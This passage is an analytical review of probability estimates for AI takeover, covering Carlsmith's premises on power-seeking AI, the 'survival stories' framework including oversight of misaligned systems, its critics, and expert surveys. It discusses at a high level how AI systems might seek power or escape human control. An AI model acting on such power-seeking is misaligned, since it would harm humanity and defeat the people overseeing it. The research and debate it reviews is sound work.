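The third and fifth premises reduce the total most. On the third, Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to prevent power-seeking on the inputs a system would actually receive, because training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. On the fifth, he compared a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than nearly everyone losing power permanently. If both probabilities rose to 90 per cent and the others stayed the same, the total would be 26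 per cent.

He doubted the fourth premise partly because he expected "a good number of warning shots" before any failure on that scale. The attack on Hugging Face could reasonably count as one, and the pauses that followed show that companies do respond. His premise depends on whether such responses are adequate, which is still unclear.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely too heavily on these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The outside reviewers Open Philanthropy commissioned disagreed far more. Thorstad's total was 0.00002 per cent and Soares's was more than 77 per cent. Some of this spread comes from multiplying the premises' probabilities together, since someone who thinks each premise half as likely as Carlsmith did gets a total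 64 times smaller.

For the six premises to have a combined probability of 95 per cent, they would have to average about 99.1 per cent, each given the ones before it. Six premises at 95 per cent each give 74 per cent, and six at 90 per cent give 53 per cent. The combined probability also can't exceed that of the least probable premise, so someone who was certain of everything else but accepted Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the fifth premise would end up at 40 per cent.

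Literal certainty is even harder to justify, because no evidence can lower a probability of 100 per cent. Suppose researchers made a discovery ten times as likely in a world where people keep control as in one where they lose it. That discovery should lower an estimate of takeover from 99 per cent to about 91 per cent, but it would leave an estimate of 100 per cent unchanged.

### Whether many steps make the answer too low

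Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting an event into many stages and multiplying cautious guesses. Carlsmith takes this criticism seriously and discusses three ways his method could mislead.

People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises to an argument lowers their combined probability whatever the subject. If a forecaster never gives a premise more than 90 per cent, the combined probability can't exceed about 53 per cent with six premises, 28 per cent with twelve or 12 per cent with twenty.

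People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. If developers have already released systems that caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then safety methods have failed, people have ignored warnings and the systems are formidable. All of this makes the next premise more likely than it looks today, so a forecaster who forgets it will give the later premises probabilities that are too low.

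The last problem is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, so Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

His main reply is that using fewer premises can also bias the estimate, by hiding how many separate things have to go wrong. Some events do require many conditions. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. When he rephrased it in terms of how people might avoid catastrophe, he got about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding it. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six numbers.

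The objection is a good reason to suspect that 5 per cent was too low, and Carlsmith doubled it within about a year. It doesn't justify a figure near 100 per cent. Someone defending such a figure can point to other routes to takeover, such as gradual disempowerment, and then doesn't need each premise to be 99 per cent likely. But they do have to show that those routes are nearly certain to succeed if the first one fails. If Carlsmith's route had a 60 per cent chance and the others together had a 50 per cent chance whenever it failed, the total would be 80 per cent.

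*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers a calculation that adds routes as well as multiplying steps. It starts with the probability p<sub>1</sub> that someone develops transformative AI and the probability p<sub>2</sub> that this AI then takes over. Doom follows if the AI turns out not to be both well aligned and open to correction, and the two ways of failing have probabilities p<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub>:

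p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>.

With invented values of 80 per cent for p<sub>1</sub> and 50 per cent for the rest, the probability of takeover is 40 per cent and the probability of doom is 30 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent is the probability that a benign AI takes over and brings enormous wealth. A person's P(doom) can therefore be lower than their probability of takeover.

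### Four ways to survive

Instead of asking what would have to go wrong, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to go right. The argument they examine, which first appeared in a philosophy journal in 2025, has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail:

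- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research;
- alignment, in which powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Hawthorne and his co-authors define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. A world in which AI systems governed but left people largely free in their private lives would count as survival, although it would be a takeover if it happened against human wishes. Their definition of destruction is narrower than takeover, which lowers their estimates, but they consider the next few thousand years rather than just the period to 2070, which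 raises them.

The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. The table shows the paper's calculations for five imaginary forecasters. The figure for each story is the chance that the story succeeds if those to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
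| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their figures for each story differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because every story faces serious difficulties. Investment and talent keep advancing AI, a ban needs worldwide agreement, powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight has to keep working for thousands of years. They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. For example, if the two plateaus have a combined 80 per cent chance, the risk is below 5 per cent only if alignment and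 oversight together have more than a 75 per cent chance of working when both plateaus fail.

This method is less open to the complaint about multiplying cautious guesses, since a reluctance to use extreme figures can raise or lower the probability of survival, depending on the forecaster's starting point. But near-certainty of destruction is still hard to reach. Even the pessimist's estimates give humanity a 34 per cent chance of survival. For destruction to be 95 per cent likely, the four stories would have to fail with an average probability of about 98.7 per cent each.

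### What the four stories may leave out

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) uses the paper to remind readers of the philosophical limitations of "linear" models of risk. An invented example shows how estimating each layer separately can mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the world is well prepared, in which case each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the world is badly prepared, each layer has a 90 per cent chance of failing. The first layer's overall chance of failing is then 50 per cent. The forecaster could easily assign 50 per cent to the other three layers as well, and multiply the four figures to get the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent.

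The correct answer is about 33 per cent. If the first layer fails, the world is probably badly prepared, so the chance that the second also fails rises to 82 per cent, and the chances for the third and fourth rise to nearly 90 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues' formula is sound because they ask for probabilities that take earlier failures into account. But the example shows how much the result depends on forecasters actually doing this, which was also one of Carlsmith's worries about his own premises.

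Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that the paper doesn't seriously challenge the alignment story. His main point is that conflict does not imply destruction. Nation states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but this alone isn't good reason to think they will destroy humanity. A convincing argument would have to describe a mechanism for that destruction, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. He also argues, much as Thorstad does, that we can't tell how far a system would go to get power just from the fact that power is useful.

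In their December 2025 reply, Cappelen and colleagues argue that states deter one another because they can do comparable damage, whereas humanity might have no way to deter much more powerful AI systems. They add that over thousands of years, even conflict between states carries a serious risk of extinction. This is a fair answer about superintelligent systems, but it relies on the disputed capability premise. They also say their challenges are meant to show that alignment has a substantial probability of failing, not to prove that it will fail. They treat instrumental convergence as one consideration that lowers the chance of success by a few percentage points. Svarc's objection, even if correct, would therefore only lower their estimate of the probability of failure.

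Vredenburgh questions whether a plateau in AI progress would make people safe. She compares the risk to that of a financial crisis, which can happen without any single powerful bank causing it. Banks gradually run down their reserves and become more dependent on one another, until a shock they would once have survived brings down the system. Widespread use of fairly weak AI could make society similarly fragile, so a halt in progress might come too late. She also thinks the definition of existential risk should include a future in which people survive with extremely low well-being.

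Cappelen and colleagues accept that they left out this last possibility. On slow risks, they reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would already count as extremely powerful by their definition, so no technical plateau would have occurred. This keeps their categories consistent, but it also means that a technical plateau requires AI progress to stop at a much lower level than the name suggests. Forecasters who overlook this will overestimate its chance of success.

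Vredenburgh also has doubts about precaution. A rule against choices that carry a high enough chance of very serious harm might require a government to stop AI development as a whole, yet permit every individual step, because each adds only a little risk. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a sensible government would also consider how today's decision makes later, riskier ones more likely. They agree with her that real politics may not work this way.

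Dung notes that this method and Carlsmith's tend to err in opposite directions. A list of ways to survive tends to overestimate the risk because it may be incomplete, and a list of ways to be destroyed tends to underestimate it for the same reason. He suggests using the first as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. His example of a missing survival story is a world with many very capable AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take control because the others would stop it.

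Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. A host who considers illness, a better invitation and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons for staying away. The comparison is generous to them because hosts know from experience why guests cancel, and there is no such experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence. Dung's bounds also hold only if the individual figures are right. Carlsmith's revised 10 per cent and the pessimist's 66 per cent can't simply serve as the two ends of a range, because they cover different outcomes over different periods.

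### What surveys have found

Surveys can at least show whether a few writers' opinions are typical. In 2023, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as extinction.

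Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey. He objected that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that machines could already outperform people. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the sample would make the profession look more worried than it is. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, contrasts the survey with one from University College London that used open-ended questions. But answers to open-ended questions mostly show what comes to mind first. A researcher could consider misinformation the most pressing problem and still think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

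Both the optimists and the pessimists among the AI Impacts respondents were uncertain. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, so most of them did not think disaster was inevitable.

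Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, although 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may seek them out while sceptics see no reason to. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and familiarity with an argument doesn't show whether it is sound.

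*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that unfamiliarity is only a small part of the explanation. The institute brought together 22 people with opposing views and had them examine one another's reasons at length. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records on other subjects, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

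The two groups were much closer about the long run. The institute also asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Much of the dispute seems to be about how quickly AI could become dangerous and how much time people will have to adapt. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. They expected the answer to one of the best of these questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

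Even the most worried groups put the risk well below certainty. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The attendees chose to work on the problem, so they are not a fair sample of experts. Carlsmith makes the same point about himself and his colleagues, and worries that spending time with people selected for their concern distorts his judgement.

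### Individual statements and conditional claims

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He said the company was "trying its best". His remark followed the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives but gave no probability in the statement the article quotes. Hubinger's estimate is notable because he works at a leading developer and it covers only ten years, but it is a statement of belief, with no published calculation that others could check.

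The most extreme estimates are further apart. LeCun has put his figure below 1 per cent, while Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, has put his above 99 per cent. Yampolskiy is one of very few researchers whose estimate is close to a claim of inevitability. He relies partly on a kind of impossibility argument that doesn't establish that AI systems will seek power. He could still be right, but averaging his figure with LeCun's wouldn't produce a better estimate, because both men draw on much the same evidence and disagree about what it means.

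Most of these estimates concern what will happen overall, so they count against the claim that takeover is certain whatever anyone does. They are much weaker evidence about the conditional thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone could be 99 per cent sure that a superintelligence built with present methods would take over, but think there is only a 25 per cent chance that anybody will build one that way this century. That person's estimate of takeover by this route would be just under 25 per cent, about the same as the median at the summit. Another person might expect superintelligence within a few years and think there is a 25 per cent chance of losing control of it. If surveyed only on the overall probability of takeover, both would give about the same answer.
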